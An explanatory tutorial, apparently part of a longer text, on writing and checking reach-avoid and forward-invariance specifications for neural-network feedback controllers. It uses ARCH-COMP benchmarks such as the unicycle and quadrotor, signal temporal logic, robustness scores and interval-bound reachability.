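# Reach-avoid and forward-invariance specifications for learned controllers: how to write and check them

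## Learned controllers in a feedback loop, and what the two properties mean

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of a machine and adjusts the machine's inputs in response. A thermostat does this with one rule, and an autopilot does it with equations that engineers derived from physics. A learned controller instead uses a neural network, whose parameters come from training on examples or on simulated trial and error. Researchers have used such networks to control drones, humanoid robots and cars.

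Two properties cover much of what an engineer wants to establish about such a machine before it runs. A reach-avoid property holds if every possible run from a given set of starting conditions reaches a goal by a deadline and never touches a forbidden region. For example, a drone might have to climb to one metre within five seconds without hitting anything. A region is forward invariant if every run that starts inside it stays inside it forever. A drone that must never leave its flight corridor needs a forward invariant region inside that corridor.

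### The parts of the loop

The plant is the machine under control. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as a car's position, heading and speed, that determines its future motion when combined with everything that later acts on the plant. The input u contains the quantities the controller sets, such as an acceleration command. The disturbance w contains influences that nobody sets and that engineers know only within bounds, such as a gust or a motor's error. A differential equation x′ = f(x, u, w) gives the state's rate of change x′ at each moment. A trajectory is the path the state follows from one starting state under one particular disturbance.

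A controller π that computes the input u from the state x closes the loop, because the input then depends on the state it changes. The closed loop is the plant together with its controller. When the controller is a neural network, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, call this a neural feedback system. They also allow for a sensor between the state and the network, such as a camera whose image varies with light and weather. Most of the verification literature deals with the simpler, state-based case, in which the network receives the exact state.

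Networks are trained as controllers mainly by imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, an existing controller supplies pairs of states and inputs, and supervised training fits the network to them. The existing controller is often a model predictive controller, which at every step solves an optimisation problem over the plant's predicted future and applies the first input of the solution. The trained network replaces the optimisation at each step with a single evaluation, which takes less computation. In reinforcement learning, the network tries inputs in simulation and training favours those that lead to more reward, so no existing controller is needed.

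Neither training method guarantees that a controller will behave as intended. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that imitation can overfit and that reinforcement learning can find unintended behaviour that scores well. Networks trained either way may also fail in situations unlike their training, or when an attacker makes small changes to their inputs.

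### Three ways to write the loop

Continuous feedback is the simplest form on paper. The network acts at every instant:

x′(t) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

Digital controllers do not work like that. In a sample-and-hold loop the controller reads the state once per control period Δ and keeps its output constant until the next reading:

x′(t) = f(x(t), π(x(kΔ)), w(t)) for kΔ ≤ t < (k+1)Δ, with k = 0, 1, 2, …

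The command stays constant between readings while the plant's state keeps changing. This is the standard form in ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmark problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had twelve benchmarks and four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach). Because immrax supports only continuous feedback, its developers analyse the benchmarks without holding the command constant.

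The discrete-time form drops the differential equation and keeps only a rule for jumping from one step to the next. Forward Euler integration supplies such a rule: take the rate of change at the start of a step of length δ and follow it in a straight line to the end. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write it as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + δ·(F(xₖ) + Bπ(xₖ) + εₖ), with εₖ ∈ E

where F is the plant's motion without control, B is a matrix that routes each control output to the state variable it drives, and ε is a disturbance from a bounded set E. This form has no states between the steps.

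A plant with a single state variable is enough to see that these are three different systems. Take x′ = x + u. With u = 0 the state runs away from zero exponentially. Now add a network of two neurons,

u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x)

where ReLU(z), the rectified linear unit, equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. For positive x only the left-hand neuron is active and u = −2x; for negative x only the right-hand one is, and again u = −2x. The network therefore computes −2x exactly, and anyone can check a claim about this loop by hand.

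Under continuous feedback the loop becomes x′ = −x, so x(t) = x(0)·e⁻ᵗ. Under sample-and-hold the plant follows x′ = x − 2xₖ during each period, which gives xₖ₊₁ = (2 − e^Δ)·xₖ. An Euler step gives xₖ₊₁ = (1 − δ)·xₖ. Over half a second, with Δ = δ = 0.5, the state shrinks to 61% of its initial value under continuous feedback, 35% under sample-and-hold and 50% under Euler, so a proof about one form does not automatically apply to another.

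### The unicycle and the quadrotor

Two of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks serve as running models. The unicycle is a crude car on a flat plane:

- x₁′ = x₄ cos x₃
- x₂′ = x₄ sin x₃
- x₃′ = u₂
- x₄′ = u₁ + w

The pair (x₁, x₂) is the position, x₃ the heading in radians and x₄ the speed. One control input sets the turning rate and the other the acceleration, which the disturbance w can shift by up to 0.0001. The nonlinearity lies in the products of speed with the cosine and sine of the heading. (The documentation of JuliaReach calls x₃ the velocity and x₄ the steering angle, but the equations only make sense the other way round.)

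The unicycle's network, which has about 3,500 weights and biases, learned from a model predictive controller. Its output layer also uses ReLU, so the raw outputs are never negative. Subtracting 20 from each allows negative commands, so the car can brake as well as accelerate and turn either way. The car starts about 10.5 units from the origin at speed 1.5. Ten seconds later, it must be close to the origin and almost at rest, with its heading near zero.

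The quadrotor is a drone with four rotors and twelve state variables: north position, east position and altitude (x₁ to x₃); longitudinal, lateral and vertical velocity (x₄ to x₆); roll, pitch and yaw angle (x₇ to x₉); and roll, pitch and yaw rate (x₁₀ to x₁₂). The model goes back to a 2008 technical report by R. W. Beard, *Quadrotor dynamics and control*, which JuliaReach lists among its references. Three of the twelve equations show where the difficulty comes from:

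- x₃′ = sin(x₈)·x₄ − sin(x₇)cos(x₈)·x₅ − cos(x₇)cos(x₈)·x₆
- x₆′ = x₁₁x₄ − x₁₀x₅ + g·cos(x₈)cos(x₇) − g − u₁/m
- x₇′ = x₁₀ + sin(x₇)tan(x₈)·x₁₁ + cos(x₇)tan(x₈)·x₁₂

The altitude's rate of change depends on all three velocities, each weighted by sines and cosines of roll and pitch. When the drone is level, the altitude equation reduces to x₃′ = −x₆, so a positive x₆ means descent. The equation for x₆ contains products of state variables, such as pitch rate times longitudinal velocity. The roll equation contains the tangent of the pitch angle, which grows without bound as the pitch nears 90 degrees.

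In the equations, the control input u₁ is divided by the mass m = 1.4, so it acts as thrust beyond what the drone needs to hover. The other two inputs, u₂ and u₃, are torques in roll and pitch, although Sasaki and colleagues describe all three as torques. The model sets the yaw torque to zero and gives the drone equal moments of inertia in roll and pitch, so a yaw rate that starts at zero stays at zero. The JuliaReach version of the model omits the terms that vanish as a result.

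| | Unicycle | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons, 2 outputs | 12 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid (S-shaped) neurons, 3 outputs |
| Control period | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Horizon | 10 s (50 periods) | 5 s (50 periods) |
| Disturbance | w between −0.0001 and 0.0001 | none |
| Initial set | x₁ ∈ [9.5, 9.55], x₂ ∈ [−4.5, −4.45], x₃ ∈ [2.1, 2.11], x₄ ∈ [1.5, 1.51] | x₁ to x₆ each in [−0.4, 0.4]; x₇ to x₁₂ equal to 0 |
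| Goal | x₁ ∈ [−0.6, 0.6], x₂ ∈ [−0.2, 0.2], x₃ ∈ [−0.06, 0.06], x₄ ∈ [−0.3, 0.3] | x₃ ∈ [0.94, 1.06] |

The initial sets differ greatly in size. The unicycle's box is at most 0.05 wide in any direction, while six of the quadrotor's variables each span a range of 0.8. The quadrotor's goal is also less clear than it appears in the table. The competition requires the altitude (misprinted as "attitude") to settle in the band and remain there, with a horizon of 5 s. The code in the JuliaReach documentation tests only the last set it computes before the horizon ends, so a drone that entered the band, left it and came back in time would pass.

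### Both properties in words and in symbols

Both definitions use the reachable set. For a set I of starting states, the reachable set R(t) is the set of all states the closed loop can occupy at time t, starting anywhere in I and under any allowed disturbance. For the scalar loop under continuous feedback with I = [−1, 1], R(t) = [−e⁻ᵗ, e⁻ᵗ], which shrinks toward zero as t grows.

A reach-avoid property needs an initial set I, a goal set G, an unsafe set A and a horizon T. It holds if every trajectory from I enters G at some time up to T and no trajectory is in A at any time up to T:

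- Reach: for every x(0) ∈ I and every allowed w there is a t ∈ [0, T] with x(t) ∈ G.
- Avoid: R(t) ∩ A = ∅ for every t ∈ [0, T].

The unicycle and quadrotor benchmarks have no unsafe set, so they only require the system to reach its goal. Another ARCH-COMP benchmark, the navigation task, also requires it to avoid an obstacle. A robot with much the same equations as the unicycle starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates at 6 s. The obstacle is a square that spans 1 to 2 in both coordinates, on the straight line from the start to the origin.

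In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues define the reach property slightly more strictly than the wording above. For each starting state, they require a single step at which the state is in G whatever the disturbances have been. The two definitions differ only when there are disturbances. Trajectories from the same starting state could then all reach G without ever all being in it at the same step, which would satisfy the wording above but not the formal definition.

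A set S is forward invariant if no closed-loop trajectory that starts in S ever leaves it:

- For every x(0) ∈ S, every allowed w and every t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ S.

*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) calls a set "robustly forward invariant" if trajectories that start in it stay in it under every disturbance in a stated range. If a forward-invariant set S contains the initial set I and does not intersect the unsafe set, no trajectory from I is unsafe at any time, so the avoid requirement holds over every horizon. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, uses the operator "eventually" for reaching a set and "always" for staying in it.

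In the scalar loop, the reach-avoid property depends on the time bound T, but forward invariance does not. Let I = [−1, 1], let the goal be [−0.1, 0.1], let every state with |x| ≥ 2 be unsafe, and let T = 3. The reach-avoid property holds because the trajectories from I stay within [−e⁻ᵗ, e⁻ᵗ], which lies inside the goal from t = ln 10 ≈ 2.3 onward. With T = 2 it fails, because the trajectory from 1 is still at 0.135 when time runs out. The interval [−1, 1] is forward invariant, as is every interval [−a, a], because every state in this loop moves toward zero.

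If the controller works as before until t = 3 and then switches off, the reach-avoid property still holds, because it puts no condition on anything after the deadline. But once the controller is off, x′ = x, and the trajectory that started at 1 climbs from 0.05 and enters the unsafe set at about t = 6.7. The controller u = −x fails in the opposite way. It gives x′ = 0, so every set is forward invariant, but the trajectory from 1 stays at 1 and never reaches the goal.

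Reaching a goal does not mean staying in it either. If we shrink the goal to [0.05, 0.1] and start from [0.4, 1], again with u = −2x, every trajectory enters the goal within 3 s and then leaves at the lower end. The trajectory starting at 0.4 is inside from about 1.4 s to 2.1 s, and the one starting at 1 is inside from about 2.3 s to 3.0 s. The trajectories are therefore never all inside at once, which matters for how verification tools test the reach half.

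### Why simulation is not enough

The obvious way to test either property is to simulate the loop from many starting states and look for a violation, a search usually called falsification. A single trajectory refutes a reach-avoid property if it enters the unsafe set or stays outside the goal until the deadline, and refutes forward invariance if it leaves S. In the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach refuted one double-pendulum benchmark with a single run from the corner of the initial set where all four variables equal 1.3. A run from the top corner of the airplane benchmark's initial set violated the specification within seven control periods. Manganaris and colleagues class falsification among methods that are good at finding bugs but give no guarantee.

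No number of successful runs can prove either property, because a box of starting states contains infinitely many points. If the scalar controller had a few more neurons that pushed its output close to 0 for every state above 0.999, trajectories starting there would drift outward and [−1, 1] would no longer be invariant. A test with a thousand random starting points would miss this defect about six times in ten. Sampling covers the starting states much less well when there are more state variables. Testing ten values for each of the quadrotor's six uncertain variables already takes a million runs, and neighbouring values would still be almost 0.09 apart. Disturbances add further cases because they can take a different value at every moment. Forward invariance must also hold for all time, and a simulation covers only a finite time.

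Even a simulated run that violates the specification needs checking, because the simulator rounds numbers and only approximates the differential equation. When CORA finds such a run, it repeats the run with set-based analysis, "as simulations are not sound". Akinwande and colleagues, who study vision-based systems, recompute unsafe trajectories in higher-precision arithmetic before counting them.

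Verification tools cover all trajectories at once by computing with sets instead of points. They can rarely compute the reachable set R(t) exactly for a nonlinear plant with a network in the loop, so they compute an over-approximation R̂(t), which is guaranteed to contain R(t). The algorithm in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) does this for sample-and-hold loops, one control cycle at a time, and returns a set that encloses everything reachable up to the final time. If R̂(t) misses the unsafe set at every t, then so does R(t). If R̂(t) lies wholly inside the goal at some t, then every trajectory is in the goal at that time. Akinwande and colleagues prove in *Closing the Loop* that passing both checks is sufficient for a reach-avoid property. It is not necessary, because the scalar loop with the goal [0.05, 0.1] has the reach property even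 though the second check cannot succeed at any single time.

A method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when it is false of the model. Over-approximation makes a method sound because it can only err by making sets too large. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "don't know" would be sound. The harder task for a tool's developers is to compute sets tight enough to decide whether the property holds.

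The scalar loop in Euler form, with steps of 0.1, shows how a method can fail to prove a true property. From [−1, 1], the true set after one step is [−0.9, 0.9]. A crude method might bound the state and the control separately, as x ∈ [−1, 1] and u ∈ [−2, 2], and ignore that u always opposes x. It then obtains [−1.3, 1.3] after one step and about [−2.2, 2.2] after three, which overlaps the unsafe region |x| ≥ 2, although no real trajectory goes beyond 1. The result is inconclusive because the method has found neither a proof nor a trajectory that fails. JuliaReach's result on the quadrotor is also inconclusive. Sasaki and colleagues report that simulations indicate a correct controller, but that the tool's sets are too imprecise to prove it from the full initial set.

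## Writing the property as a formal specification

Checking a reach-avoid property with a tool requires an initial set, a goal, an unsafe set, disturbance bounds and a horizon. It also requires a decision about whether the system may enter unsafe states after reaching the goal. Changing any of these can make a true claim false.

### Sets, disturbances and deadlines

The initial set is usually a box, and shrinking the box weakens the property. In the CartPole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a moving cart. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA verified the benchmark for a box with sides 40% of their original length in all four dimensions, which is about 2.6% of the original volume.

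A goal need not restrict every state variable. In the navigation task, the robot can reach the goal with any heading and speed, whereas the unicycle must be almost at rest when it reaches its goal.

Unsafe sets take more varied shapes. The attitude-control benchmark, which concerns the rotation of a rigid body, has a six-dimensional unsafe box, so a state is unsafe only if all six coordinates lie in their intervals at once. The adaptive cruise control benchmark defines safety as a relation between variables, requiring the gap to the car ahead to be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. A spacecraft-docking benchmark has a speed limit that grows with distance from the target. No tool has yet solved this benchmark, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the limit being nonlinear. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, allows a different unsafe set at every step,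 which can represent an obstacle moving along a known path.

The specification needs to give a range for the disturbance w and a rule for how w may change over time. The unicycle benchmark gives only the range. JuliaReach's developers model w as an unknown constant in that range, so their proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run.

Human choices can play the same role as a disturbance. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, networks advise a pilot every second to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot often has three accelerations to choose from. The specification covers every combination of choices. Some tools cannot handle that efficiently, so the organisers also accept two simplified versions. In the middle version, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in the worst-case version, the pilot always picks the one that brings the two aircraft closer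 together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the middle version safe and find a violation in the worst-case version. This violation makes the full specification false for that climb rate, which checking only the middle version would not have revealed.

Timing requirements also differ. The unicycle must reach its goal within 10 s, while the navigation robot must be there at exactly 6 s. The CartPole controller must keep the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity within 0.001 of zero at every moment from 8 s to 10 s.

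The remaining choice is whether the system must avoid unsafe states only until it reaches the goal or until the time horizon T. For example, suppose a point starts in [2, 4] and moves left at constant speed, x′ = −1. The goal is [0, 1], every state x ≤ −1 is unsafe, and T = 4. The trajectory from 2 enters the goal at t = 1, leaves it at t = 2 and becomes unsafe at t = 3, so it meets the specification only if avoidance ends on arrival. Ending on arrival suits a vehicle that parks at its goal or hands over to another controller there. *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) requires safety only until arrival. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) requires it at every step of the horizon.

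### Signal temporal logic

A sentence such as "reach the goal safely within 10 s" leaves several of these choices open. Writing the property in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language, forces the writer to settle them. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* to state properties of real-valued signals that change continuously, such as voltages or positions.

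An STL formula describes a single trajectory. Its smallest parts are inequalities on the state, such as x₃ ≥ 0.94, which "not", "and" and "or" join into larger statements. Three operators add time, with a window [a, b] that counts from the current moment t:

- always[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at every time from t + a to t + b.
- eventually[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at some time from t + a to t + b.
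- φ until[a,b] ψ holds at t if ψ holds at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ holds at every time from t to t′.

"Until" is enough to define the other two, because "eventually φ" means "true until φ" and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ".

The definition of "until" varies between papers. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) uses the version above, in which φ must still hold at the moment of arrival. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) requires φ to hold only before arrival. If the goal overlaps the unsafe set, a trajectory that stays safe until it arrives in the overlap satisfies only the second definition.

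With G for the goal and A for the unsafe set, the variants of the two properties become:

- Avoid until reach: (x ∉ A) until[0,T] (x ∈ G)
- Reach, and avoid over the whole horizon: eventually[0,T] (x ∈ G) and always[0,T] (x ∉ A)
- Reach and stay: eventually[0,s] always[0,d] (x ∈ G), for arrival by time s and a stay of length d
- Invariance: always[0,∞) (x ∈ S), for trajectories that start in S

A closed loop satisfies a specification if every trajectory from the initial set, under every allowed disturbance, satisfies the formula.

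The specification for the navigation task does not need to cover what happens after arrival, because the arrival time is the end of the 6 s horizon. "Avoid until reach" with the window [6, 6] is therefore the same requirement as avoidance over the whole horizon.

A reach-and-stay specification needs two numbers, a deadline and a length of stay. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit design: a signal x must always satisfy |x| < 6, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The reach-and-stay part is written eventually[0,600] always[0,300] (|x| < 1).

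An invariance property must hold over a time window with no end. The original signal temporal logic (STL) cannot express such a window, because Maler and Nickovic built it on a bounded subset of an earlier real-time logic. The version of STL that Manganaris and colleagues describe permits a window with an infinite upper limit.

### Robustness: by how much a trajectory passes

Besides true or false, STL gives each trajectory a number, its robustness. A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative value that it violates it. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

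- An inequality h(x) ≥ 0 has the value h(x).
- "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- For φ until ψ, each possible arrival time scores the smaller of two values: ψ's value at that time and φ's lowest value up to then. The robustness is the best score over all arrival times in the window.

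Suppose three samples of a trajectory are 3, 2 and 0.5, states above 4 are unsafe and the goal is |x| ≤ 1. The safety margin 4 − x is 1, 2 and 3.5 at the three samples, so "always safe" has robustness 1. The goal margin 1 − |x| is −2, −1 and 0.5, so "eventually in the goal" has robustness 0.5. Reaching the goal and avoiding the unsafe set over the whole horizon therefore has robustness min(1, 0.5) = 0.5. Avoid-until-reach also has robustness 0.5, with the third sample as the arrival time. If a fourth sample of 4.5 follows, avoid-until-reach stays at 0.5, but the whole-horizon version drops to −0.5.

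In this example the number means that moving each of the three samples by less than 0.5 in any direction cannot make the trajectory fail. In general the value depends on how the engineer scales each inequality, because "and" compares margins that may have different units. The unicycle's goal allows an error of 0.6 in x₁ but only 0.06 in heading. Without scaling, a car that stops exactly at the centre of the goal therefore scores 0.06, however much room it has in position.

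A falsifier can search for violations by looking for the starting state with the lowest robustness. Robustness can also guide training. Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, train network controllers to make the average robustness large while keeping control effort low. Their formula combines a task with an "always avoid" term for each obstacle. But a high average does not guarantee that the worst trajectory satisfies the formula, and robustness computed at sampled times does not reflect what the plant does between them.

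### From formulas to tests on reachable sets

STL's definitions apply to one trajectory, so they do not translate directly to the reachable sets that a verification tool computes, as *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) points out. Besset and colleagues handle this with three truth values. For the goal |x| ≤ 1, "in the goal" is true for a computed set [−0.5, 0.8], because every trajectory is inside, and false for [1.2, 2], because every trajectory is outside. It is undetermined for [0.5, 1.5], which lies only partly inside the goal.

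The overall result can be determined even when the answers at some moments are not. "True or undetermined" is true, so "eventually" is true if the whole set lies in the goal at one moment, even if the answer at every earlier moment was undetermined. But "true and undetermined" is undetermined, so a single undetermined answer leaves "always" undetermined, even if the answer at every other moment is true.

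With R̂(t) for an over-approximation of the reachable set, the four formulas turn into these tests:

| Property | Test that is sufficient for a proof |
|---|---|
| Avoid until reach | R̂(t*) ⊆ G for some t* ≤ T, and R̂(t) ∩ A = ∅ for every t ≤ t* |
| Reach, and avoid over the whole horizon | R̂(t*) ⊆ G for some t* ≤ T, and R̂(t) ∩ A = ∅ for every t ≤ T |
| Reach and stay | for some t* ≤ s, R̂(t) ⊆ G for every t from t* to t* + d |
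| Invariance | with S as the initial set, R̂(t) ⊆ S for every t ≥ 0 |

A computation over a finite time horizon cannot by itself prove that S is invariant, so tools use certificates or arguments about the boundary of S instead.

For a continuous-time plant, "every t" has to include the moments between time steps. Kochdumper and Bak therefore use an alternating sequence of sets, one for each time point and one for each interval between two points. They write formulas about this sequence in reachset temporal logic. When the specification consists of linear inequalities, an STL formula can be converted into checks of whether a set intersects a polytope (a region with flat faces), combined with "and" and "or". The conversion assumes that every time window in the formula starts and ends on a multiple of a fixed time step.

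The reachable set at a single instant is enough to check the reach half of the specification, and it is often tighter than the set for an interval. In simulations, the unicycle reaches its goal only at the last moment, so JuliaReach's developers test the set at t = 10 rather than the set for the final interval.

Failing one of these tests does not refute the property. If half of the trajectories hit an obstacle, the reachable set at that moment is partly inside the unsafe set and partly outside. The test result is then undetermined, even if the reachable set is exact. Refuting the property requires a smaller set that lies entirely inside the obstacle, or one trajectory that enters it.

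### When no single arrival time suits every trajectory

Every trajectory can reach the goal without all of them ever being in it at once, as in the scalar loop with the goal [0.05, 0.1]. The reach property has the quantifier order "for every trajectory, there is a time", whereas the test reverses that order and so requires a single time at which every trajectory is in the goal.

The point that moves left at constant speed shows the gap. A trajectory that starts at x(0) in [2, 4] enters the goal [0, 1] at t = x(0) − 1, which is between 1 and 3. The exact reachable set, R(t) = [2 − t, 4 − t], is always 2 wide, so it never fits inside the goal, which is 1 wide. Computing the set more precisely cannot help, because it is already exact. Splitting the initial set helps here, because all trajectories from [2, 3] are in the goal at t = 2 and all those from [3, 4] are in it at t = 3.

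Kochdumper and Bak illustrate the same problem with a system whose trajectories all satisfy an STL formula, even though the test on whole sets rejects it. The test in effect includes spurious paths that switch between states no real trajectory connects. Their own verifier avoids this by tracking which parts of the initial set and inputs satisfy each inequality at each time.

*A New Strategy* uses both quantifier orders. For forward analysis, Akinwande and colleagues let the arrival step depend on the starting state. For backward analysis, which starts from the goal and works back in time, they require every state in the initial set to be in the goal after the same number of steps. In the example, the states that will be in [0, 1] after t seconds are [t, t + 1], which is too narrow to contain the initial set [2, 4] for any t.

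Disturbances can cause this gap even for a single starting state. Suppose the point starts at 3 and moves left at a speed that varies between 0.5 and 2, with the goal [0, 0.5]. Every trajectory enters the goal within 5 s. But the fastest leaves it at 1.5 s and the slowest doesn't reach it until 5 s, so the two are never in the goal at the same time. Splitting the initial set cannot help because it has only one point. This case also fails the stricter definition in *Closing the Loop*, which fixes the arrival step before the disturbance is known.

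A specification can also quantify over control inputs. Choi and colleagues compute the states from which some control input can complete the mission, which an engineer can use to determine whether the plant is capable of the task. A trained controller produces one input in each state, so a proof about it does not quantify over control inputs.

### Probabilistic reach-avoid

A probabilistic reach-avoid property replaces "every trajectory" with a probability. The engineer describes the disturbance by a probability distribution and chooses a level p. The property holds if, from every starting state in I, the trajectory satisfies the reach-avoid formula with probability at least p:

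P(the trajectory from x(0) satisfies φ) ≥ p for every x(0) ∈ I

With p = 0.99, up to one run in a hundred may fail from any given starting state. If the probability also covered a random choice of starting state, the controller could fail every time from a set of starting states with a total probability of 1%. A probabilistic specification is the natural choice for unbounded noise, such as normally distributed noise, for which a worst-case guarantee is often impossible. Besset and colleagues prefer the worst-case approach because probabilistic methods may miss rare or worst-case behaviour. Certificates similar to Lyapunov and barrier functions can prove probabilistic properties.

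### Benchmark sentences with more than one meaning

In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues describe requirements on signals as hard to express, partly because so many features can characterise a signal's behaviour. Two ARCH-COMP benchmarks illustrate the difficulty.

The quadrotor's altitude x₃ has to settle in the band B = [0.94, 1.06] and "remain" there, and the horizon is 5 s. Whether a flight meets this requirement can depend on how "remain" is interpreted. For example, the drone might enter the band at 2 s, overshoot it at 2.5 s, return at 4 s and drift out at 6 s.

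| Reading | Formal version | The imagined flight |
|---|---|---|
| In the band at the end | x₃(5) ∈ B | passes |
| In the band from a settling time s onward | always[s,5] (x₃ ∈ B) | passes for s = 4, fails for s = 3 |
| No exit after the first entry | for some τ ≤ 5, x₃ is outside B before τ and inside B from τ to 5 | fails |
| Arrival by 5 s, then in the band forever | eventually[0,5] always[0,∞) (x₃ ∈ B) | fails |

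If the sentence is written as "there is a time τ ≤ 5 such that x₃ stays in B from τ to 5", it only requires the drone to be in the band at 5 s, because τ can equal 5, and the word "remain" adds nothing. The JuliaReach code, which checks the last computed set, comes close to this weak reading, and the competition's result tables label the benchmark simply "reach". Specifying a settling time would remove most of the doubt. CartPole has one, as does the single-pendulum benchmark, in which the angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s.

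In the attitude-control benchmark, the doubt is about whether the property is supposed to be true. Sasaki and colleagues write that the system should not reach the unsafe box within 3 s. They then add that they want to "show that the above specification does not hold". Written out, the specification is:

- for every x(0) ∈ I: always[0,3] (x ∉ A)

Its negation is:

- for some x(0) ∈ I: eventually[0,3] (x ∈ A)

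One unsafe trajectory would prove the negation. Yet CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all report the "avoid" property as verified, and if those results are correct, no such trajectory exists. The added sentence makes sense only if "specification" means reaching the box, in which case the goal is to prove that no trajectory reaches it.

The results table for immrax lists the benchmark as falsified, but the accompanying text describes it as verified. Elsewhere, Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control among the benchmarks where immrax's continuous feedback most visibly changes the outcome. A different verdict is therefore possible, but which one immrax reached is unclear from the report.

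### File formats

With a shared file format, authors would have to resolve such questions before running a tool. The ARCH-COMP category has no such format for complete closed loops. Sasaki and colleagues explain that the organisers distribute the specifications as a plain text file and the plant models in simple forms such as MATLAB functions. The networks come in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, among others. Each team therefore has to translate the English specifications into its own code. The organisers suggest a standard that would state the input set and the type of property. They also consider a single file that adds the connection between controller and plant, the control period and the specification.

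They are modeled on VNN-LIB, a standard language for questions about a neural network on its own. A VNN-LIB file lists constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and a solver looks for an input that satisfies them all. One could use such a file to check whether any state in the unicycle's initial box makes the network command an acceleration above some limit. VNN-LIB has no built-in way to describe the unicycle's equations of motion or the 0.2 s control period, so it cannot directly express where the unicycle will be after 10 s.

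The announcement *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* lists libraries for C++, Python, Julia and Agda. Agda is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and its library contains a complete formal definition of what each query means. The quadrotor benchmark has no comparable definition of "remain".

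## Computing forward reachable sets with the network in the loop

Checking a specification with reachable sets requires an over-approximation R̂(t) of the reachable set at every relevant time. Forward methods compute R̂(t) one control period at a time, starting from the initial set. The result depends heavily on how the method represents sets, because a representation that omits the relation between state and command can make a stable loop look unstable.

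### One control period at a time

For a sample-and-hold loop, each period takes four steps:

1. Take a set R̂ₖ that contains every state the loop can be in at time kΔ. At the start, this is the initial set.
2. Bound the network over R̂ₖ. This gives a set Ûₖ that contains every command the network can issue from those states.
3. Enclose the plant's motion during the period, for every state in R̂ₖ, every command in Ûₖ and every allowed disturbance.
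4. Pass the set at the end of the period on as R̂ₖ₊₁, drop the old commands, and repeat until the horizon.

In the third step, *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) treats the command as a constant extra state variable (u′ = 0), so that a standard reachability algorithm for differential equations can handle it. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* does the same. The algorithm divides the period into shorter time steps and returns enclosures of the motion, called flowpipes. The avoid test uses all of these enclosures, while the computation for the next period starts from only the set at the final instant.

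The procedure is sound by induction. If R̂ₖ contains every true state, then Ûₖ contains every true command, and the third step encloses every true motion. But any excess in R̂ₖ carries over into R̂ₖ₊₁. If each period widened the set by 1% too much, the excess would reach 64% after the unicycle's 50 periods, and after 500 periods the set would be about 145 times too wide. CartPole has 500 periods because its controller reads the state every 0.02 s over a 10 s horizon. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on that benchmark because of this high frequency.

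### Interval bounds

The simplest methods store a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, they take the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. ReLU and sigmoid never decrease, so applying them to both limits gives the limits of the neuron's output. Bounding a network this way takes little more computation than evaluating it twice.

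Interval arithmetic treats the plant's equations in the same way, but the bounds can depend on how the equations are written. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) illustrate this with the function (x₁ + x₂)² in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*. With both variables in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 4]. The expanded form x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² gives [−2, 4], because interval arithmetic bounds each term independently.

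Interval arithmetic can also overestimate the range of a network's outputs. If a network adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), its output is |x|, which lies in [0, 1] when x is in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once.

In the scalar loop with an Euler step of 0.1, the next state is

xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + 0.1uₖ

For x in [−1, 1], the controller u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) has the range [−2, 2]. Treating x and u as independent gives a crude reachable set of [−1.3, 1.3], while the true set is [−0.9, 0.9].

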